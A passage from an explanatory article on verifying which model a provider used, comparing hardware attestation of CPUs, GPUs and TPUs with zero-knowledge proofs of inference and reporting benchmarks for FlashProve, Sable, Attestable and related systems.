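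Even with two valid reports, a remote user does not know that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. Schambach and colleagues describe a GPU report that signs the verifier's nonce and the GPU's own measurements, and a CPU quote that covers the virtual machine. Neither signature identifies the other device. Suppose a dishonest operator runs the doctor's service in a genuine TDX virtual machine but attaches an unprotected GPU. The operator forwards the nonce to a protected H100 in another building, collects a fresh report and sends it to the doctor's client with the TDX quote. Both reports pass, and the patient's history goes to the unprotected GPU.

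The virtual machine's own software can prevent this if its driver requires a protected session and the verifier confirms that the GPU in that session signed the report. The user can rely on these checks only if the CPU's quote covers the code that performs them. On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement often covers only the firmware, so an honest operator has to deliberately arrange for the quote to cover that code. The software could also put a hash of the GPU's report in the 64-byte field of the CPU's quote to show the user which GPU it checked.

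With these checks in place, the GPU's location no longer matters much, because only a genuine, protected GPU holds the key to the data. But the protection then depends on the CPU's quote. An attacker who can forge one can fake a virtual machine that appears to have made the checks. The physical attack TEE.fail used a borrowed GPU attestation in this way.

### Native support or a bridge from the CPU

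Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for confidential inference. NVIDIA's GPUs are an example of the first, in which the accelerator has its own trusted execution environment, with isolation, encryption and attestation built in. Data can reach the accelerator in two ways. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, so the CPU passes along data it cannot read. The CPU then needs no protection of its own, but all processing of the prompt, even splitting it into tokens, has to happen on the accelerator. In the other, the CPU decrypts the data inside its own trusted execution environment and encrypts it again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's staging buffers work this way, so the user has to check both the CPU and the GPU.

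The second design is for accelerators that lack these features or whose owner does not use them. A trusted execution environment on the CPU controls the accelerator and treats it as part of the protected environment. The accelerator cannot attest to its own state, so the user relies on the CPU's software and on whatever prevents other programs from accessing the device.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes such a system, which the company was developing. Most of the software that serves the model stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often without putting secrets at risk. A small program called the loader, running in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the weights and prompts, sends them to the accelerator, and encrypts the results before returning them. To the rest of the system, the loader looks like an accelerator.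 It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. A security chip records a hash of each stage of the loader's start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the final value is correct.

This arrangement requires more trust in the cloud operator than NVIDIA's does. At the time, Anthropic found that methods for sharing encrypted CPU memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so it planned to rely on its computing providers for the data centre's physical security and for a trustworthy hypervisor. TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to remove the need to trust the hypervisor. Anthropic called the work early research and urged accelerator makers to build confidential computing into their chips.

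### Google's confidential TPU

Google makes its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and on 9 November 2026 it announced a confidential version, the TPU 8tx. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the new system uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a training chip Google announced in April. The main change for security is that the CPU beside the chip is now a fifth-generation AMD EPYC, which supports SEV, instead of Google's own Axion.

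AMD gives the fullest description of the protection. The system verifies each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit between the CPU and the TPUs. This description matches Trusted I/O, which AMD lists as a new feature of this EPYC generation. If the system does use Trusted I/O, the TPU 8tx does not use the software-encrypted staging buffers that NVIDIA's GPUs were still using at the start of the year.

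AMD promises only "hardware isolation" while the TPU is computing. The wording suggests that Google, like NVIDIA, relies on access controls for data in the accelerator's memory, but neither company has made this clear. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that key security details remain unpublished. To check a TPU as Gu and colleagues checked the H100, outsiders would need to know who certifies its identity key, what its attestation report measures, where the reference values come from and how the links between TPUs work. TechRadar also found that Google's documentation still said customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Google's product page listed the system as "coming soon" in mid-November, and Tom's Hardware reported no prices, specifications or shipping dates.

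The missing details matter more because Google plans to let some customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres. A company could place its weights on a machine in someone else's building and rely on attestation to keep the building's staff out. AMD's certificates would cover the CPU. If Google's certificates cover the TPU, the company would be trusting a manufacturer that doesn't run the building. But a customer renting the same system in Google's cloud would have to trust the operator's own claims about the TPU, much as an AWS Nitro user does for all of the hardware.

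## The case for proof: how a reply is tied to fixed weights

Attestation requires the user to trust a chipmaker and sometimes the cloud operator. Supporters of proof want a guarantee that depends on neither. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists four kinds of evidence that a provider could attach to a reply: trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proof. Solberg argues that only a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone and lets anyone check the reply at any later time without the weights.

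In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) also objects that attestation ties users to particular processors and does not cover Google's TPUs, though Google's new confidential TPU weakens that point.

A proof should be secure even against someone who owns the server, because cryptographers define its security against a cheat who can run any program on any hardware. Soldering a probe to the memory or extracting every key in the machine might expose the patient's history, but it does not help anyone make a false proof pass. For the same reason, a proof does not show which processor did the work, or when. Song describes the prover's claim as possession of a valid record of the computation. A provider could write the doctor's summary with a cheap model and run the advertised one on the text afterwards, but the proof would pass only if the advertised model gave the same summary. The provider would save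 no money this way, because running the advertised model afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference.

### The exact statement

Call the weights *W*, the published commitment *c*, the prompt *x*, the reply *y*, and the random seed used in choosing tokens *s*. *F* is the full specification of the computation. The provider proves this statement:

The prover knows weights *W* such that Commit(*W*) = *c* and *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*) = *y*.

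The verifier has everything in the statement except *W*.

The proof must show that the prover knows weights that match the commitment and produce the reply, not just that such weights exist. The commitment is far shorter than the weights, so vast numbers of different weight sets share it, and for almost any reply, some of them would probably produce it. A proof of existence would therefore be little evidence that the committed weights produced the reply. But nobody can find a second set that matches the commitment, so a prover who knows matching weights must have the committed ones. Cryptographers define "knows" to mean that anyone with full control over a successful prover program could extract the weights from it.

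*F* has to include every rule that affects the text. Solberg's version specifies the rounding, how each token is chosen and when the reply ends. Without the stopping rule, a provider could cut the summary short, because the beginning of a valid reply would also count as valid. The seed comes from a hash that includes a nonce the client chooses, so the provider can't pick the randomness. The provider could still refuse to answer until a nonce gave it a seed it liked, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

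The user also has to know which prompt the proof covers. If the provider quietly puts its own instructions in front of the doctor's text, the model has processed a different *x*. Solberg requires the client to receive the full sequence and split it into tokens itself, whereas Song's design hides the provider's instructions behind a separate commitment. The client must also get *c* and the fixed constants in *F*, such as its tables, from a public registry. A server that supplied the tables could choose ones that changed the model.

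Since the reply already exists, the proof only has to cover a single prefill-style pass over the prompt and reply, and show that the sampling rule picks each token of the reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished text. Proving the generation process directly would require either a statement whose size grows with the square of the text's length or a compute-intensive simulation of computer memory.

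### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

*Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) describes the general form of an interactive proof. A verifier sends queries over several rounds, a prover answers them, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the claim.

Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true statement if the prover follows the rules. An honest provider that ran *F* can therefore prove its replies. Solberg allows an exception for inputs that push an intermediate value out of its permitted range. *F* is undefined for these inputs, so an honest prover has to stop without producing a proof.

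Soundness means that no prover with realistic computing power can get a false statement accepted, except with a tiny probability called the soundness error. A provider could achieve both properties by sending the doctor the weights, since the doctor could then rerun the model.

Zero knowledge rules that out by requiring that the proof reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. To show that a proof meets this requirement, cryptographers describe a program, called a simulator, that has no access to the weights but produces messages nobody can distinguish from a real proof. The doctor can therefore work out nothing more from the real proof than from the simulator's output, which contains no information about the weights.

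This guarantee covers only the messages. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The system also doesn't hide the model's architecture.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Rusins Freivalds, a computer scientist, devised a way to check a product with much less work than computing it. Let *A* hold the data entering a layer and *B* the layer's weights:

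A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The prover claims that *C* is the product. The verifier picks a random vector, say *r* = (1, 2), and multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*:

Br = (5·1 + 6·2, 7·1 + 8·2) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (1·17 + 2·23, 3·17 + 4·23) = (63, 143).

Multiplying the claimed *C* by *r* gives (19 + 44, 43 + 100), which is also (63, 143), so the check passes. If the prover changes 50 to 51, *Cr* becomes (63, 145) and the check fails.

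Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes 3*n*². Solberg's main test model, Qwen2.5-32B, has a width of 5,120. At that size the product takes about 134 billion multiplications and the check about 79 million.

The prover must not know *r* before committing to *C*. A prover who knew that *r* was (1, 2) could replace the second row of *C*, (43, 50), with (41, 51). The errors would cancel, since 43 + 2·50 and 41 + 2·51 both equal 143. With *r* = (1, 3), the false row gives 194 and the true one 193.

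If the verifier chooses each entry of *r* at random from *q* possible values, a false product has at most a 1/*q* chance of passing. When a row of *C* contains an error and every entry of *r* is fixed except one that multiplies a wrong number, at most one value of that entry makes the errors cancel. The bound is 1% with 100 values, and about one in two billion with the 2,130,706,433 values in Solberg's basic number system.

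The check does not solve the doctor's problem, because the verifier needs *B*, which contains the secret weights. The verifier would also need the intermediate results of every layer.

### Finite fields and whole numbers

Proof systems work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*. Any result of *p* or more is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. If *p* is 101, then 63 + 50 = 12 and 51 · 2 = 1. Addition and multiplication are exact, and every number except zero has an inverse. The random checks depend on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* equals zero at no more than *d* points.

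Wrapping makes cheating possible because an equation can hold in the field but be false for ordinary whole numbers. Modulo 101, for example, an entry of 151 is the same as 50. The proof must therefore show that values stay within bounds. In Solberg's system, the largest sums in the model's linear layers stay below 2²⁹, or about 540 million, which is safely under the prime. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT uses a far larger prime, so any intermediate value fits, but arithmetic on such large numbers is slower.

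Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and an exponent. The processor rounds after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Solberg points out that a model's results also depend on the GPU program and on how many requests the GPU handles together. A tiny difference can change one token, and therefore every later one.

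A proof needs a single correct answer, and whole-number addition gives one because the sum is the same in any order. It also leaves less to check. A proof of floating-point addition has to cover the alignment of exponents and the rounding at every step, whereas a system using whole numbers can add thousands of products exactly and round once at the end.

Qu and colleagues quantise the model, replacing each real number *x* with an integer *q* using *x* = *S*(*q* − *z*), where *S* sets the scale and *z* is the integer that stands for zero. With *S* = 0.01 and *z* = 0, a weight of 0.73 becomes 73 and an input of 1.25 becomes 125. Their product is 9,125 at a scale of 0.0001. To return to the original scale, the prover divides by 100 and rounds to 91, and it must prove that it rounded correctly.

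The drawback is that the proof covers the integer model, so the provider has to serve that model. Song considers this a basic flaw. An ordinary floating-point server gives different output from the integer version on long texts and wherever two tokens are almost tied, so an honest provider cannot prove those replies. Song proposes to keep the floating-point model and prove that randomly chosen parts of the calculation stay within a rounding tolerance. This suits real services better but gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

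### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol removes the verifier's need to read whole matrices. It begins by replacing each matrix with a polynomial that gives the matrix's entries when its variables are 0 or 1. Number the rows and columns of the example 0 and 1. The polynomials are

A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k

B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j

C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij.

For example, *C*(1, 1) is 50, the bottom-right entry. But the polynomials also have values at points that match no entry, such as *C*(2, 3). The rule for multiplying matrices becomes

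C(i, j) = A(i, 0)·B(0, j) + A(i, 1)·B(1, j),

and if it holds for all the entries, it holds everywhere. If even one entry is wrong, it fails at almost every point of a large field. The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks random values, say *i* = 2 and *j* = 3. The prover claims that *C*(2, 3) = 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial *g*(*k*) = *A*(2, *k*)·*B*(*k*, 3), which works out as (5 + *k*)(8 + 2*k*) = 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*².
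3. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks a random *k*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144.
5. The two sides now need to establish only that *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144.

A claim about a whole matrix product has become a claim about one value of *A* and one of *B*.

If the prover again uses 51 instead of 50, *C*(2, 3) becomes 106 and the honest *g* no longer has the right sum. The prover could instead send 43 + 18*k* + 2*k*², which adds up to 106. At *k* = 4, however, this polynomial gives 147, while the true values of *A* and *B* still multiply to 144. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a random *k* exposes the cheat unless it is one of those points.

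Larger matrices need more variables, and each variable summed over adds a round. A width of 5,120, padded with zeros to 8,192, takes 13 rounds. The chance that a false claim passes all 13 rounds is at most 26 divided by the size of the field. Solberg draws the random values from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so the chance is less than one in 10³⁵. The verifier reads 13 short polynomials, whereas a square matrix of width 5,120 has 26 million entries.

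The data in *A* came from the previous layer, so the verifier checks that layer next, starting with the remaining claim about *A*(2, 4). The checks run backwards from the reply to the prompt, whose tokens the verifier already has. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies this method to any computation arranged in layers. *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, a post promoting Inference Labs' own toolkit, says the protocol avoids computationally intensive commitments to every intermediate step. For language models it avoids only some of them, because steps other than simple additions and multiplications still require many commitments.

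### Lookup arguments for softmax and division

A model uses softmax to set how much each token is influenced by the others. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, which requires exponentials and a division. Normalisation, which keeps values in a steady range between layers, requires a square root. A finite field offers no direct way to compute any of these as a model does, and Qu and colleagues note that one earlier approach needed thousands of relations to prove a division or an exponential.

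Their own method lets the prover supply the answer and prove only that it is right. To divide 143 by 63 and drop the remainder, the prover supplies 2 and proves that 143 − 2·63, which is 17, lies between 0 and 62. For the square root of 143, rounded down, the prover supplies 11 and proves that 143 is at least 11² and less than 12².

Numbers in a field wrap around, so the prover must separately prove that a number is between 0 and 62. For 17, the prover shows that it appears in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 62. A table for a large range would be enormous, so Qu and colleagues use a technique called Lasso to split it into smaller ones. A 32-bit number, for example, has four bytes, and the prover can look up each byte in a table of 256 rows instead of using one table with over four billion rows.

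The prover handles exponentials similarly. Suppose a public table lists 1,024 · e^(−x), rounded to a whole number, so 0 gives 1,024, 1 gives 377 and 2 gives 139. If three tokens have scores 0, 1 and 2 below the highest, the prover looks up these three values, adds them to get 1,540, and divides each by the total. The resulting probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, the same as exact softmax to one decimal place. Solberg's actual table has about 8.4 million rows.

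A lookup argument proves that every value in a long private list appears in the table. In the LogUp method, which Solberg uses, the prover first combines each input and output into a single number with random multipliers. It then proves that two sums of fractions are equal at a random point *Z*:

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup *aᵢ*, and the right side has one for each table row *v*, multiplied by *m*(*v*), the number of times the prover used that row. If the prover makes up an exponential that isn't in the table, its fraction appears only on the left, and the sums differ at almost every *Z*.

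The one exception is that in a field of size *p*, *p* copies of the same false value disappear from the sum, because they add up to *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is zero. Running a text of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Solberg's prime *p*. Solberg therefore splits them into batches of at most 2³⁰ lookups, which is less than *p*, and checks every batch.

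### Committing to the weights

The sum-check example ended with the claim that *B*(4, 3) = 16, but only the prover knows *B*. A polynomial commitment fixes the polynomial in advance and lets the prover later prove its value at any single point. An ordinary hash of the weights would not help, because the verifier would need the whole file to check it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the same tools to training, makes a polynomial commitment to each array of weights instead of treating it as an unstructured file.

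One kind of polynomial commitment relies only on hash functions. The entries of *B* form the list (5, 6, 7, 8). To evaluate *B* at *j* = 3, the prover folds each neighbouring pair (*a*, *b*) into *a* + 3(*b* − *a*), which gives (8, 10). Folding again with *k* = 4 gives 8 + 4(10 − 8) = 16, the claimed value. Each fold halves the length of the list.

The verifier must check these folds without reading the list, so the prover encodes the list with a Reed–Solomon code. To do this, the prover uses the numbers as the coefficients of another polynomial and records that polynomial's values at twice as many points. The encodings of any two different lists differ in more than half of their places, even if the lists differ in only one weight. The prover hashes the encoded values, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash can serve as the commitment.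 The prover commits to each folded list in the same way. The verifier asks for values at random places and checks that each list follows from the one before.

Every value the prover opens reveals something about the weights. Solberg's system opens 153 random places per proof without masking them, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight. This is harmless if the model's weights are already public. For a closed model, the prover has to mask the values by mixing random numbers into the commitment and the other messages. Masking can limit how often a provider reuses a commitment. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a FlashProve commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one.

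Another kind of commitment relies on elliptic curves and often needs public parameters created from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses this kind of commitment. Its prototype generates the parameters locally, which is enough for measuring speed, but a deployed service would need a public ceremony that its users would have to trust. The claim that proofs rely only on mathematics therefore fits hash-based systems better. According to Razzaq, Anthropic also expects FlashProve's hash-based design to withstand quantum computers.

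### Removing the conversation

So far the verifier has had to stay online and choose random numbers in each round. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces those choices with hashes. In each round, the prover hashes the statement and all earlier messages, and uses the result as the random number. The verifier later recomputes the same hashes. With this change, a short zero-knowledge proof becomes a zkSNARK, a single file that the provider can attach to a reply.

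The prover must fix its polynomial before it learns *k*, or it could cheat. In the sum-check example, suppose a prover with the false value 106 knew in advance that *k* would be 4. It could send 40 + 26*k*. This polynomial gives 40 at 0 and 66 at 1, which add up to 106, and it gives 144 at 4, so every check would pass. Under Fiat–Shamir, *k* depends on the hash of the polynomial, so changing the polynomial changes *k*.

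A cheating prover can still try many false polynomials in private and wait for a lucky hash. A one-in-two-billion chance of success per attempt would be far too high, since a computer can try that many hashes quickly. In Solberg's analysis, computing *Q* hashes multiplies the chance of success by at most *Q*. Solberg puts the chance for a single attempt at 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁶⁰ hashes would leave a chance of about one in nine trillion. The calculation assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one. Cryptographers cannot prove this for any real hash function, and it is the main assumption a user of a hash-based proof has to accept.

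A single file is also easier to pass on. A hospital could store the proof with the doctor's summary and give both to an auditor years later. Qu and colleagues report a 101-kilobyte proof that anyone can download and check. They contrast it with earlier interactive methods that exchange gigabytes and cannot be converted into a file.

### The prover's work and the verifier's work

Most of the extra work in a proof comes from the intermediate values rather than the matrix products. For square matrices, the prover's sum-check work grows with *n*², while the multiplication itself grows with *n*³. An ordinary server can discard an attention score after using it, but the prover has to commit to the score, show that it is in range and prove the exponential that follows. In Solberg's 16,384-token example, the record contains about 600 billion committed numbers, too many for the memory of the GPU or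 its host, so the prover handles one layer at a time and recomputes values it has no room to store.

GPUs are also less suited to proving than to inference, because they have special circuits for multiplying low-precision matrices but none for arithmetic modulo a prime or for hashing. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer model.

The verifier avoids nearly all of this work. Doubling the width of a matrix adds only one round to its sum-check, and the number of random places to open depends mainly on the error the verifier will accept. Running Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens takes roughly 130 trillion multiplications. To check Solberg's proof of that run, the verifier computes about 4.2 million hashes and does some field arithmetic. An ordinary CPU can do this in under a minute without the weights.

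## Proof systems tested on language models

Sum-checks and lookup arguments work in principle for a model of any size, but the first tests used models that are tiny by current standards. A common one was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. Solberg gives times for two early systems, zkGPT and zkLLM. zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, proves a run of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, and the zkGPT paper reports 15.8 seconds for the older zkLLM on the same model. zkLLM's largest test was on LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. After a one-time step of 986 seconds to commit to the weights, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a text of 2,048 tokens on an NVIDIA A100 GPU.

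Researchers disagree about how much these runs proved. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say zkLLM covers only particular components, such as softmax. Solberg says zkLLM proves whole models, though with approximate versions of softmax and similar functions.

Gailly and colleagues present their system, DeepProve, as the first to efficiently prove a complete reply, including every generated token. It proves about 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Google's Gemma 3, which they say is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. At these speeds, proving a 500-token text takes almost three minutes on GPT-2 and almost six on Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work among several machines raises the speed to up to 1,855 tokens a minute and reduces the memory each machine needs.

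### Proofs of single layers

*NANOZK* gives each layer of the model its own small proof, so many machines can work on different layers at once. Its abstract reports a proving time of 43 seconds, a 6.9-kilobyte proof and a verification time of 23 milliseconds "on GPT-2 scale transformers".

Those figures cover only part of a model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of published results, separates the NANOZK researchers' measurements from their projections. They measured about 6.3 seconds to prove one feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, or about 43 seconds including setup. Attention, the part that relates tokens to one another, took 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 and 184 seconds at a width of 256. They proved complete layers only up to a width of 128, whereas GPT-2's width is 768. For that width, they projected about 68 seconds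 per layer on a GPU by extrapolating the measured trend and assuming a speedup. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so one GPU would need nearly 14 minutes to prove them one after another.

NANOZK can also be limited to proving the layers that affect the output most. This reduces the work, but a provider could cheat in the other layers, and the researchers acknowledge that full soundness requires proving every layer.

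*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the model even more finely, into basic operations that each have a reusable proof. Developers can combine the same operations for different architectures.

### FlashProve on a 400-billion-weight model

Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model on which Anthropic tested FlashProve, is a mixture of experts, which means that some of its layers contain many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Maverick has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic a proof has to cover.

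The model is still far larger than those in earlier tests. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report, another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, or about 51 seconds per token. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second.

Solberg reports that the prover reached that speed using one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores, while working on 24 requests at once, each with a window of 1,024 tokens. The batch took 223 seconds, so a user whose request was in it could have had the reply within seconds but would have waited nearly four minutes for the proof. The test used a third party's 4-bit version of the weights, which takes up about 200 gigabytes. That is more than twice the GPU's memory, so the prover streams the weights through the GPU in layer-sized pieces. Help Net Security reports that the host machine needs about 290 gigabytes of memory.

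Each request gets its own proof of about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so a user gains little from a powerful machine and doesn't need a GPU.

The 39 minutes of preparation for each model add little to the cost. The resulting commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. A single H100 running continuously would take almost five years to use up the commitment. A provider that proved requests one at a time would get far fewer requests from each commitment.

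The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, including the prompt. By default, the proof checks only one output token, which is the token the model ranks highest after processing the whole window. The main benchmark therefore certified 24 output tokens in 223 seconds. For the doctor's summary, a default proof could tie only the last token to the committed weights. A second setting checks every token of the reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic found no measurable difference in speed between the two settings. That is plausible, because the model processes the whole window in either case.

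Other limits would matter more to the doctor:

- The window of 1,024 tokens has to hold both the prompt and the reply. That is roughly 750 words of English, too few for many patient histories.
- The model must be a mixture of experts, which rules out models that use all their weights for every token.
- The proof covers deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its highest-ranked token. Most chat services pick tokens partly at random, and FlashProve does not check that choice.
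- It leaves out the stopping rule, so a summary that the provider had cut short would still pass.
- It covers a version of the model that computes with integers.

Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype and does not maintain the code. According to Ticong, the company has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

### Integer proofs and floating-point replies

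The need for an integer version of the model is the hardest of these limits to work around, because providers normally serve models in floating point. Anthropic compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's choices, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The test only scored the replies and did not produce full proofs.

According to Solberg, FlashProve's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of test text. The integer model reads the stored reply as it stands, so a disagreement over one word does not affect later words, but a strict rule rejects the reply after a single mismatch. If the lower rate applied independently at every position, a 100-token reply would have less than one chance in 1,000 of matching throughout. A model's own replies are probably easier to predict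 than test text, but even with a 2% mismatch rate, only about one 300-token reply in 430 would match. An honest provider would fail such a test almost every time, so a failure would be very weak evidence of substitution.

Ordinary quantisation causes mismatches too. Solberg compared several versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, with the 16-bit original. A common 8-bit floating-point version had a different top token at 4.5% of positions, and Solberg's integer version had one at 13.7%.

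One way to remove the mismatch is to serve the integer model itself, as Solberg proposes with the Sable system. The integer model is slightly weaker. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B answered 81.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 88.0% against 88.6%. The writing style can also change. The integer version of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, began 527 of its 1,319 maths answers in a rambling step-by-step style, against 92 for the original. A provider would have to tell users that they were getting the integer version, and auditors would have to test that version.

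The other way is to relax the rule. FlashProve's setting for whole replies can accept tokens other than the integer model's top choice, within limits the verifier can inspect. Such a proof shows that the committed model rates the text as likely enough to fall within the limits. As Ticong points out, it does not establish how the text was generated. A smaller model from the same family often produces the same words as the larger one, so its reply might pass. Tighter limits would catch more substitutes but also reject more genuine replies. The looser rule makes the proof resemble a statistical audit such as API-TAIL, except that the user can trust the scores without having a copy of the weights.

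Song also warns that strict rules can gradually reveal information about the hidden calculation. Whether a reply can be proved depends on that calculation, so each time a provider fails to produce a proof, it reveals something about the calculation.

Song's method checks samples of the floating-point calculation, so it does not need the integer model. In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honestly computed blocks fell outside the rounding tolerance. That result depended on the settings of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. With the default settings, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two types of operation in Qwen3-0.6B fell outside the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31, because PyTorch added partial sums at lower precision than Song's rule assumed. Changing the settings slowed a model server by less than 3%.

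Proving is still slow in Song's system, even though the system checks only samples. A full proof for one exchange of 152 tokens with Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights, took 65 minutes on a consumer GPU. A newer version takes about seven and a half minutes with half as many samples, but Song has not yet completed the argument that this version keeps the weights secret.

### Attestable's figures

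A start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026 and claimed to have solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. noze compares the announcement with the company's technical post, which is more cautious and labels its measurements "alpha results".

The post reports tests on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, using a single H100. The prover handled 53 tokens per second on one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 per second on a batch of four texts of 4,000 tokens. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 megabytes, and checking one took 157 to 648 milliseconds on a CPU. If these figures are correct, the doctor could check a proof in under a second for a text far longer than FlashProve allows, though 16,000 tokens is still only a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can read.

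Attestable also has the integer problem. Its post says that it proves operations such as softmax in floating point but converts all matrix multiplications to integers. The same post says elsewhere that inference uses floating point for almost all operations, and noze notes that the two descriptions conflict.

Outsiders can do little to check the figures. The post does not name the proof system, give the size of its finite field, or include a soundness analysis, so nobody outside the company can assess its claim of 100-bit security (that a forger would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts). The post also omits the total proving time and the memory required. The company had released no code by August, and Anthropic's report noted the same in November.

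### Why the speeds do not form a ranking

Solberg's Sable is a useful comparison because Solberg tested it on a model of similar size to Attestable's, with texts of nearly the same lengths, and published the code.

| | FlashProve | Attestable | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Weights used per token | 16 billion | 31 billion | 32.5 billion |
| GPU | H100 | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
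| Tokens per second, one 16K text | Not supported | 53 | 41 |
| Tokens per second, four 4K texts | Not supported | 77 | 65 |
| Tokens per second, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 110 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Proof size | 19 MB per request | 4–8 MB | 250–360 MB |
| Time to check | 17–21 s | 0.2–0.6 s | 27–40 s |

FlashProve has the highest speed in the table, but it uses about half as many weights per token. To correct for this, Solberg divides proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of weights each token uses. The result is 0.56 trillionths of a second per weight per token for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable. The same calculation on Attestable's figures gives about 0.42 to 0.61. The three systems are similar on this measure, while zkLLM is much slower at 30.2.

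The corrected figures can still be misleading. The work in attention grows with the square of a text's length and does not depend directly on the number of weights. Sable takes 1.57 times as long for one text of 16,384 tokens as for four texts of 4,096, the same total. FlashProve's short window avoids most of this work. Mixtures of experts, however, do badly on the measure. When Solberg ran Sable on one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights per token, the figure rose to between 3.4 and 6.3, partly because the prover still has to handle the commitment to all the weights. This makes FlashProve's 0.56 on a mixture of experts more impressive, though Sable might also have done better with shorter texts.

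Hardware accounts for part of the gap between old and new systems. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100 that zkLLM used, and its cores run faster. noze warns that comparing Attestable's H100 figures with the 150 seconds per token that a 2025 preprint reports for Llama-3 8B on a single CPU core would not measure progress.

The systems also prove different things. Unlike FlashProve's proofs, Sable's cover random sampling and the stopping rule, but they do not hide the weights as FlashProve's do. Adding zero knowledge to Sable would take extra work and could slow it down, and extending FlashProve to random sampling would give its prover more to prove. Ranking the systems directly would require running them on the same model, text and GPU to prove the same statement. Nobody outside Attestable can do this with the company's prover until the company releases it.

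## The case for cheaper checks and combinations

Supporters of cheaper checks think that most users don't need proof of every reply, and that attested hardware is too fragile to rely on alone. Virani (2026) argues in *AZR* that after so many attacks on Intel SGX, an attestation makes honest execution probable but not certain. The alternative is to make cheating unprofitable. Anchuri and colleagues point out that a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model does so across a huge number of requests, so even a check that usually misses the substitution will catch it before long. A heavy penalty may deter cheating even if each check is unlikely to detect it.

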